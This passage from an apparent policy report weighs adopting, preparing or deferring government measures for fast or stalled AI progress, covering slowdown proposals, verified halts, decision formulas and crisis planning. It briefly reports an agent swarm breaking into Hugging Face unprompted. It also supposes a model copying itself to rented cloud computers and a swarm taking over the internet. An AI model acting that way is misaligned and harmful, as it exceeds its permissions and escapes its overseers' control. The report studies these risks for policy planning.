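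The proposed reports would cover the share of research that AI contributes, the pace of efficiency gains, incidents involving internal models, and how a company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Independent evaluators could also test models before internal use, or work inside the company as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. These measures would be useful under gradual progress too, because the reports would show that it was gradual. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk of leaking trade secrets.

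Constraining an explosion in AI progress needs different tools. Chan and colleagues suggest ways to pause particular AI research jobs in a data centre, isolated networks for risky tests, and ways to check that companies or countries are keeping an agreement to slow down. Governments could also limit how far capabilities can rise within a given period. Building these tools costs far less than using them, but a government could misuse them, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

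The remaining preparations deal with consequences such as sudden job losses, international instability or loss of control over AI systems. They include emergency plans and war games to rehearse them. Medical defences may take the longest to prepare. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. Money spent on the capacity to make and deliver vaccines would also help against natural epidemics.

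The list is clearer about what the tools are than about when to use them. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a precise definition of an intelligence explosion that officials could test against data, and they do not estimate what the preparations would cost.

### A coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so in the first section's terms, they wanted governments to prepare a measure and leave its activation for later.

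OpenAI endorsed that distinction. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future", when AI development may have accelerated too far.

By September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it was time to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that the 2026 models give them plenty to study. He thinks a slowdown is urgent because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable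 swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would continue to train new models. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on safety.

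*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, turns the plan into principles for legislation. The most specific principle is a waiting period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company whose new model is much more capable than earlier ones would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Researchers would examine the model during that time, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

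One advantage of a waiting period is that its burden on companies rises and falls with the danger. A company loses little by keeping a new model out of research for 90 days if the model barely speeds research up, but it loses a great deal if the model would double the pace, which is also when outsiders most need time to examine it. Under gradual progress, the rule would therefore be only a nuisance. Someone would still have to decide which models count as "much more capable", and companies would have a reason to release improvements in steps too small to qualify.

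Amodei would also let authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. That power could do far more harm if progress is gradual, because a cautious regulator might hold back a useful model to avoid a danger that is still years away.

The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits risk directly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it describes a legal maximum enforced by independent assessors, for example less than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that ran a 1 per cent risk every month would have a cumulative risk of more than 11 per cent over a year. Assessors have no accepted way to measure such a risk, let alone to distinguish 1 per cent from 2. The group concedes that the rule needs more preparation than its alternatives and may be difficult to carry out competently. Auditors would also have to recognise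 which uses of an AI system were automating AI research.

### A verified halt, and Plan A

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work), wants governments to go further. In the path it calls "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them to stop frontier work. Because building the off switch is only preparation, a government could support it without having decided on a halt.

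MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. MIRI acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous. If progress were gradual, the treaty would have the same drawbacks but would be preventing something that was not about to happen.

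A halt also depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing. When Anthropic discussed a coordinated pause in June 2026, it wanted laboratories to be able to verify that rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could use the pause "to jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Inspectors would need to know where large stocks of AI chips are and what their owners run on them. Building an inspection system would take time, and the United States and China would have to begin while they still distrusted each other.

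The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither had to fear the other cutting corners and racing ahead.

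AI progress under Plan A would be slow only compared with what its authors expect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy could still double every year in his version of a slowdown. No large economy has ever grown that fast. If AI progress is gradual, the plan's capability limits might never bind, because the technology would not reach them before 2040 anyway. But the countries would still have built an inspection regime, opened their laboratories to a rival and restricted research. They would bear most of the plan's administrative and strategic burdens for little protection.

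The most prominent objection to the plan, as Mowshowitz paraphrases it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so the world should not make large sacrifices to deal with it. The objection is sound if superintelligence is in fact far off, but forecasters disagree about that. It is also a much stronger argument against signing the deal than against designing the inspections.

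Other critics think Plan A is too weak even if superintelligence is near. Inspectors can count chips, but a small team might discover a much more efficient way to train AI and need far fewer chips. The plan's defenders reply that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal, and would struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research without being detected. These limits would slow it considerably. But a thirtyfold gain in efficiency would make up for the missing computing power, and software has improved quickly enough in the past that planners cannot rule out such a gain over 14 years.

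### Government control of development

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private start-ups could not protect AGI from foreign spies or manage its military uses, and that officials would take charge once they understood what was coming.

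No such project has appeared in public by December 2026, but the US government has exercised a good deal of control without owning anything. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These interventions affected who could use finished models. To direct development itself, a government would need legal authority over the companies, secure data centres, staff who understand the research, and rules for compensating shareholders.

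In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would start some of that planning. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI and bar companies from deploying systems that had not complied with it. The programme would also draw up options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

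Drafting such options takes little work in any scenario. Carrying them out under gradual progress would have serious drawbacks, since the government would replace competing firms with one state programme, pay their owners, and concentrate a powerful technology in the hands of whoever held office. A takeover is also much harder to reverse than a waiting period, because researchers leave and customers find other suppliers. Even in a fast scenario, a takeover may not make anyone safer. Researchers at MIRI examined a future in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish control over its development worldwide, and judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable.

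### The case against slowing down

Some researchers doubt there is anything to slow. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he expects AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster and perhaps not. He takes the growing share of Anthropic's code written by AI as a sign that the technology is helpful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train".

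Sceptics are right that a company can automate most of its programming and still have to wait for experiments to finish or for someone to have a good idea. But Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. If the trend since 2024 continues, AI could complete projects that take experts several months by the middle of 2028. The trend could end at any point, but sceptics who rely on that should be able to explain what would end it.

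Other critics accept the danger but argue that slowing down would make it worse. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which laboratory leaders agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but none can slow down alone without falling behind. Governments face the same problem with one another. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* also criticized the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

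Amodei had given the Chinese side some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that China cannot overtake the United States during it. The restrictions make it safer for the United States to slow down first. They also make an agreement less attractive to China, which would have to accept limits on AI while the United States kept better hardware. Anthropic would benefit too, because a slowdown that preserves the current ranking of AI developers would keep it near the front.

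The argument that rivals would get ahead is strongest when a country slows down alone. It is much weaker against a mutual, verified slowdown, because neither side would fall behind. But nobody has yet shown that verification would work, and until someone does, a government that fears its rivals can reasonably refuse to slow down. That fear is not a good reason to refuse to develop inspection methods, which would give the government more options regardless of who was ahead.

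The Trump administration's position is closer to this than its rhetoric suggests. Amodei notes in his second essay that the White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and that its voluntary accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the administration has dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans in Congress have taken little action. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a stricter law, though Stanton expects a cool reception from the White House.

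Amodei rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable. He cites the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that developers can make it safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. If careful engineering cannot make superintelligence safe, waiting 90 days between generations only postpones the problem. So the choice between a slowdown and a halt depends on how hard the safety problem is, as well as on how fast AI advances.

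### If progress stalls

Hardly anyone has written a policy plan for a stall. Proposals for fast progress include draft treaties and model clauses, while a stall is usually just a scenario in which the proposed measures prove unnecessary. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that Plan A didn't adequately address a world in which self-improvement slows or stops, and the complaint applies to most other plans too.

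A stall would make only some preparations redundant, because existing models would continue to spread. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the best closed models stopped improving, open models might soon match them. Restrictions on a few frontier companies would then protect much less, and safety would depend more on defences against the misuse of AI.

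| Preparation | Value in a stall | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training and waiting periods | Little, since new models bring few surprises | Let the limits lapse but keep the legal power to restore them |
| Treaty inspections and plans for state control | Little while the stall lasts | Keep the designs and a few experts; stop paying for a standing inspectorate |
| Reporting on AI R&D automation | High, because it shows whether the stall is real | Keep it, perhaps with fewer reports |
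| Defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases | High, because existing capabilities spread | Keep or expand them |
| Emergency benefits for displaced workers | Moderate, since firms may still replace staff with existing models | Keep them ready, without enlarging them |
| A replacement for payroll taxes | Low, unless workers' share of income falls anyway | Finish the design and do not levy the tax |

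Limits on AI research should lapse unless lawmakers renew them, since they could otherwise remain after they are no longer needed and protect established companies from newcomers. But a stall would be hard to distinguish from a successful slowdown from outside, because both would bring fewer new models and flatter test results. A legislature that mistook a successful slowdown for a stall would repeal the limits while they were still working. Confidential reports from the laboratories would help to show whether researchers had run out of ideas or companies were holding back finished improvements.

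The financial side of a stall has received more attention, mainly from institutions outside AI policy. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would take about 0.4 percentage points off global growth that year. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years. The Bank expected about half of that money to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. These figures are about a year old, but they illustrate how a stall could hurt people who never use AI. Households would spend less as shares lost value, and if data-centre owners then failed to repay their loans, banks and investment funds would lose money too.

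Governments already have most of the tools for such a slump. Central banks can cut interest rates and lend to solvent banks that run short of cash, and unemployment insurance can support people who lose their jobs. To prepare for this kind of slump in particular, financial regulators could require lenders to report their exposure to AI companies and data centres, and test whether banks would survive a collapse in the value of both. Electricity regulators could make data-centre owners sign long contracts before a utility builds power stations for them, so that households do not pay for plants nobody needs.

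A failing AI company would raise problems that ordinary insolvency law was not written to handle. Hospitals and ministries might depend on its models and need time to move to another supplier. Its most valuable asset could be a model that can help someone attack computer networks, and a bankruptcy court would normally sell that model to the highest bidder. Legislators could pass a law now that requires a security review of any such sale, at almost no cost.

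Several proposals for sharing the gains from AI would also work badly in a crash. Anthropic wants the public to hold stakes in AI companies through the capital accounts described in the previous section. In a stall those shares would probably fall, leaving people who relied on them to pay for retraining or moving with less to spend. The loss would matter less to a worker who kept her job because AI had stopped improving, unless the slump that followed cost her the job anyway, in which case it would matter a great deal. A government that opens such accounts could limit the damage by capping the share of each account invested in AI companies and keeping the rest in broader funds.

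AI could keep advancing even if investment fell. Investors lost patience with internet companies in 2000, but people went on adopting the internet. Laboratories short of money might even automate more of their own research to save on salaries. If officials stopped monitoring AI because share prices had collapsed, they could miss an acceleration that began with existing hardware.

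## How can a government decide whether to adopt, prepare or leave a measure?

A finance minister considering an emergency benefit for workers displaced by AI can adopt it now, prepare it and attach a trigger, or wait to draft the law until mass displacement is obvious. The minister can compare these choices by expected value, which is the average of each choice's possible results, weighted by how likely each result is.

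### The calculation

The comparison needs eight quantities. The values in this table are invented, and the unit for benefits, harms and costs could be billions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the scenario happens | 0.2 |
| *B* | Net benefit if the measure is in force in time | 100 |
| *H* | Harm the measure does in other scenarios | 30 |
| *k* | Cost of preparing | 2 |
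| *h* | Hit rate: the chance that the trigger fires if the scenario happens | 0.8 |
| *f* | False-alarm rate: the chance that it fires if the scenario does not happen | 0.1 |
| *a* | Share of *B* that remains when the trigger activates the measure | 0.9 |
| *m* | Share of *B* that remains when the government starts only after the scenario is evident | 0.3 |

The expected values are:

Adopt = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

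Prepare = −*k* + *p* × (*h* × *a* × *B* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *B*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*

Wait = *p* × *m* × *B*

Adopting the benefit now gives a 20 per cent chance of gaining 100 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 30, which averages −4. Waiting gives a 20 per cent chance of gaining only 30, because the benefit arrives late, and an 80 per cent chance of no gain or loss, which averages 6.

Preparing costs 2 whether or not displacement comes. If it comes, the trigger has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, in which case the benefit yields 90. Otherwise the government starts late and the benefit yields 30. The average is 78, and a 20 per cent chance of 78 is worth 15.6. If displacement does not come, there is a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm starts the payments and does 30 of harm, which lowers the expected value by 2.4. Subtracting this and the cost of preparing leaves 11.2, so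 preparing is the best choice.

The minister does not need to know *p* exactly. With the other values fixed, waiting is best if *p* is below about 10 per cent, preparing is best between about 10 and 51 per cent, and adopting is best above that. Two advisers who put *p* at 15 and 45 per cent should therefore both recommend preparing, even though they disagree a good deal about the future.

That wide range depends on a good trigger. If the hit rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the range in which preparing is best narrows to about 19 to 34 per cent, because a government that missed most real cases would often pay for preparation and still start late.

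Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of preparing gives a simpler test. Preparing beats waiting if

*p* × *h* × (*a* − *m*) × *B* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*

The left side is what the government can expect to gain from an earlier start, and the right side is what it can expect to lose through preparation and false alarms. In the example, the left side is larger, at 9.6 against 4.4. The difference *a* − *m* matters most when comparing measures. A central bank can cut interest rates in an afternoon, so it has little to prepare and loses little by waiting. A country that needs a vaccine factory or a way to inspect AI data centres loses most of the benefit if it starts late. False alarms can also make waiting the better choice. At a probability of 20 per cent, this happens once the false-alarm rate passes about 32 per cent.

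The formula slightly undervalues preparation. It assumes that a false alarm does its full harm, though officials might notice and stop the payments within weeks. It also assumes that if the trigger fails to activate the benefit when it is needed, a prepared government responds no faster than an unprepared one, though a minister with a finished law and tested software could activate the benefit manually.

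### The value of waiting

Under the usual cost-benefit test, a measure is worth adopting if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. In the example, this is true at any probability above 23 per cent. But at 25 per cent, adopting is worth 2.5, waiting is worth 7.5, and preparing is worth about 15. Adopting passes the test despite being the worst of the three choices, because the test compares it only with never adopting the measure.

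Economists noticed the same mistake in how firms decide on investments. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a firm that can spend $800 to build a factory that makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $386 in today's money, even though the firm gives up the first year's sales.

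Being able to decide later, with better information, is therefore worth $86, which is called the option value of waiting. If the price falls, a firm that waited will not build, so it avoids spending $800 on a factory that is worth $550.

If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. Waiting has option value only if the firm can't get its money back after investing and can still invest later. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already derived a formula for the best time to invest when both benefits and costs keep changing, and found in simulations that option value can be significant.

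A prepared measure resembles a call option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. The government pays *k* for the ability to activate the measure, and if the scenario never comes, it loses little more than that. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for a firm considering AI. The firm can deploy the technology at a cost it cannot recover, run a cheap pilot, or wait. Piloting and waiting both leave the larger decision open, but of the two, only a pilot shows the firm how AI fits its own work. The small assistance programme that Mittal and Manning propose for displaced workers would be a pilot in this sense.

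*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a caution from earlier research that a staged decision is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, can lose only a limited amount, and will face a meaningful decision about whether to go ahead. Government preparations can fail each of these conditions. A government that has planned a benefit has no right to pay it if parliament must still pass the law. A standing inspectorate whose budget grows every year does not have a limited cost. And if the press and the opposition would force a minister to activate a finished scheme, preparing it is closer to adopting it than the budget suggests.

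### What the formula omits

The formula uses one value of *p*, but forecasters disagree about that value. Suppose one adviser puts the probability at 5 per cent and another at 60 per cent. With the invented numbers, the sceptic should recommend waiting and the other adviser should recommend adopting the benefit now. Averaging their estimates would hide this disagreement. It is more useful to ask how much each would expect the government to lose by preparing instead. Preparing is neither adviser's first choice, but both could accept it. The sceptic would expect a loss of about 2.5 compared with waiting, and the other adviser would expect a loss of 4.4 compared with adopting. If the government adopted the benefit, the sceptic would expect it to lose 25 compared with waiting.

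*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought remained to act. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures.

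Irreversible harm is also hard to fit into the formula, which assumes that a later gain can cancel a loss of 100. If a developer releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, no later policy can recall every copy. Environmental economists have long recognised that irreversibility can be a reason either to wait or to act early. A power company that installs expensive filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time. For AI, the balance depends on the measure. Nationalising a laboratory is hard to undo, so the case for waiting is strong, while a delay in securing a laboratory against theft could allow an irreversible loss.

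A government that waits also assumes that it will learn more with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means scaling up a technology and observing the results. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, while scaling up can make a dangerous technology impossible to withdraw. A government cannot always learn enough by waiting, because some effects of AI on jobs will appear only after many firms have used it. The company that controls the technology may also scale it up faster than society would choose, since it gains much of the profit and bears only part of the harm.

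Finally, the formula assumes that a government's choice does not affect anyone else's. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to keep a competitor out of the market. Similarly, a country that waits on AI may fall behind a rival. A country that visibly prepares to control frontier laboratories may also alarm its rival into moving faster, which would make the scenario it was preparing for more likely. Sarma and colleagues observe that predictions of early AGI also attract money and talent, which may bring it closer. They compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, which became a target that the whole chip industry worked to meet.

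Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. It is more useful to ask how likely mass job displacement would be with and without a tax credit for retaining staff.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Robust decision making is a planning method for cases where people cannot agree on probabilities. Analysts look for a policy whose results are acceptable in all or nearly all scenarios, rather than the one with the highest expected value. They test a proposed policy against a wide range of scenarios, identify the conditions under which it fails, change it to deal with them, and test it again. They involve the people who will have to live with the result. Mengesha and colleagues place the method within a broader field,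 decision making under deep uncertainty, whose ideas have shaped planning in US defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection.

This table gives the result of each choice in the earlier example without using *p*. The results for preparing are averages over whether the trigger fires.

| Choice | If the scenario happens | If it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 100 | −30 | 30 |
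| Prepare | 76 | −5 | 24 |
| Wait | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Suppose the minister requires a gain of at least 50 if displacement occurs and a loss of no more than 10 if it does not. Only preparing meets both conditions. She could also choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a choice's result and the best result available in the same scenario. That option is also preparing, with a maximum regret of 24.

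The two standards give different answers if the trigger is poor. If it catches only 40 per cent of real cases, preparing yields 52 if the scenario happens, which still meets the minister's conditions. But the maximum regret from preparing rises to 48, and adopting the measure now has the smallest maximum regret. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret only if the trigger catches at least 70 per cent of real cases.

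The method shifts disagreement from probabilities to which results are acceptable, a question elected politicians are better qualified to settle. It still needs estimates of how well a trigger will work. Choosing the scenarios can also bring judgements of probability back in unnoticed, since few planners would include one they considered absurd.

### A pilot for AI crises

In the summer of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried a version of this approach on AI, which they call capability-based planning. They wanted to find out which capabilities a government needs in a crisis, such as cutting off a dangerous model's computing power. They tested the method on four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

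The team built a grid for each type of crisis so that they wouldn't choose only the scenarios that came to mind first. Each grid used three yes-or-no features, giving eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI is concentrated in a few places, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun improving itself. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose the more severe. This produced a library of 28 scenarios, or 29 by another count in the paper. The team had seen the danger of a less systematic collection in the United States, where 12 of 15 official planning scenarios for national emergencies involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them.

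The team then listed 65 capabilities, each a combination of an action and a target. It rated a capability in a scenario by asking three yes-or-no questions, which it calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

Two three-point scales follow, one for effectiveness and one for side effects. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. The response might fail unless officials cut off those computers. But officials with no legal power over cloud companies and no contacts there could not do it in time.

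The question about special preparation corresponds to *m* in the formula. A government loses little by waiting if it can improvise the capability during the crisis, but otherwise it will have it only if it prepares in advance.

From the same ratings, the team worked out which capabilities a government should put first under five decision rules.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
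| No-regret | It meets a need, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

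Most rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top under nearly all of them. The decisive-only rule was the exception, because coordination helps in most crises but seldom ends one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model counted in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. If the broader pattern held, ministers could begin work on coordination before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

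The team judged that governments would usually need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control (62 per cent) and concentration of power (57 per cent). It was smaller for biological attacks (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing agencies could do part of the work.

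When a response depends on several capabilities at once, they should go through the expected-value calculation as one package rather than one at a time. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a single missing one could defeat the whole response. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all of them were ready would be only 28 per cent. A government could prepare the 11 cheapest, report good progress and still be unable to contain the crisis.

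These results rest on too little evidence to guide a budget. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and didn't use an outside panel. Its ratings of capabilities that no government has tried are informed guesses. The agreement between the five rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same effectiveness ratings, and a capability rated highly in many scenarios would tend to rank well under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues present the rankings as illustrations and acknowledge that giving every scenario equal weight makes the choice of scenarios a hidden form of weighting.

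The method also covers only what a government should be able to do, not when to invest in a capability that only some scenarios require or what should trigger its use. Still, it suggests a first step that takes few resources, which is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check whether its officials already know the people they would have to call.

### Writing the scenario down

A grid can show that a capability is useful in many scenarios without showing whether a particular policy would work in any of them. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by having whoever recommends it write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. As they write, they should keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is following their own incentives.

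The group found a gap in its own plans this way while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that programs better than any human. When the writers reached the agreement, they realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was keeping it, because much of the technology to do this did not exist. They revised the earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology. Writing the scenario also changed the group's real priorities.

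In terms of the formula, the group had assumed that a pause would have a large benefit, then found that most of that benefit depended on preparation nobody had done. The group would not have discovered this from an abstract argument for a pause, because such an argument would not have covered the day inspectors had to start work.

For a smaller policy, the AI Futures Project suggests adding it to the scenario one considers most likely and seeing whether anything changes. If nothing does, the next step is to find a scenario in which the policy matters and ask how likely that scenario is. If the policy helps only in a very contrived scenario, its probability of mattering (*p*) is low, even if the outcome in that scenario is very good.

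Passing the test is not enough to justify a policy. A skilled writer can make almost any policy succeed in one scenario, and the group acknowledges that people tend to overestimate how likely a story is once they have imagined it in detail. It therefore recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points. The question about incentives also has limits. One reader replied that political leaders often act from pride or on a whim, so a story in which every government pursues its interests may be less realistic than it looks.

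### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build up their ability to regulate it well later. They direct this argument both at people who would leave AI to the market and at people who want strict rules immediately. Their argument rests on four premises.

They assume a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They do not defend this premise, and they address readers who already accept it. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says that "even a small chance" is enough. That premise is easier to accept, but the argument then depends more on the size of the stakes.

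They add that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should respond. This is their main reason for not writing detailed rules now, and they support it with examples of technology laws that aged badly. This uncertainty is hard to dispute, because forecasts differ so widely. But a government might still sensibly forbid a few things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, without knowing how AI will develop.

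Their next premise is that a technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. They compare it with nuclear weapons, which even committed defenders of free markets would not let private citizens buy. The premise is aimed at readers who would rely on the market alone. Such readers could accept it and still answer that existing laws and agencies provide enough oversight, so the argument depends heavily on its next step.

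Governments need years to hire experts, set up secure ways of testing models and write suitable legal powers. If they begin only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response. In the formula, this means that *m* is low. Uncertainty is a reason to prepare because of this lead time, without which a government could wait and see.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should prepare in ways that hardly slow innovation. They recommend confidential reports from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at laboratories, and higher pay for public-sector experts. They estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required only about five companies to send one email every few months. They also suggest a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call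 on in an emergency.

Most of these measures are close to robust, although Winter and Bullock, who proposed them, say they would be mostly redundant if AI progress plateaued. That may be too pessimistic, since existing models would continue to spread during a plateau.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reach a similar position from defence strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open, rather than trying to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

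### Does a small chance of success justify almost any spending?

Winter and Bullock use "radical" in their title to mean that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort ..." on preparation. They count only harm to innovation as a serious cost. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect on such an important transition would justify its cost a thousand times over.

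A $1 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of success would be worth a thousand times its cost only if success were worth $20 trillion, about as much as all American workers would earn in 2030 in Anthropic's scenarios. It would break even if success were worth just $20 billion. Preventing one very damaging cyberattack on banks or power grids might be worth that much, so a large programme of testing and security could well pay for itself. The argument for spending much more than governments do now still holds, but the thousandfold return is an unsupported claim.

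The importance of the transition is also not enough to show that the measure is worth its price. Suppose a good transition is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and the measure, if it succeeds, raises the chance of a good one by one in 100,000. Success is then worth $1 billion, and a 5 per cent chance of success is worth $50 million. A government that paid $1 billion for the measure would be paying 20 times its expected value.

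Low probabilities also give more weight to harm in the scenarios where the measure is not needed. If *p* is 0.05 in the original example, the government should wait even if preparation is free, because the expected harm from false alarms is 2.85 and the expected gain from an earlier start is only 2.4. Winter and Bullock can fairly answer that a testing laboratory does little damage if nobody needs it. Their reasoning is therefore much safer for hiring staff and collecting reports than for a standby power to halt AI training, which could do great harm if someone used it by mistake.

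Sarma and colleagues warn that a vivid enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, and that warning applies here too. They add that the losses from precaution are easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Winter and Bullock's reasoning would also justify almost unlimited spending on pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, and no government could afford that for all of them.

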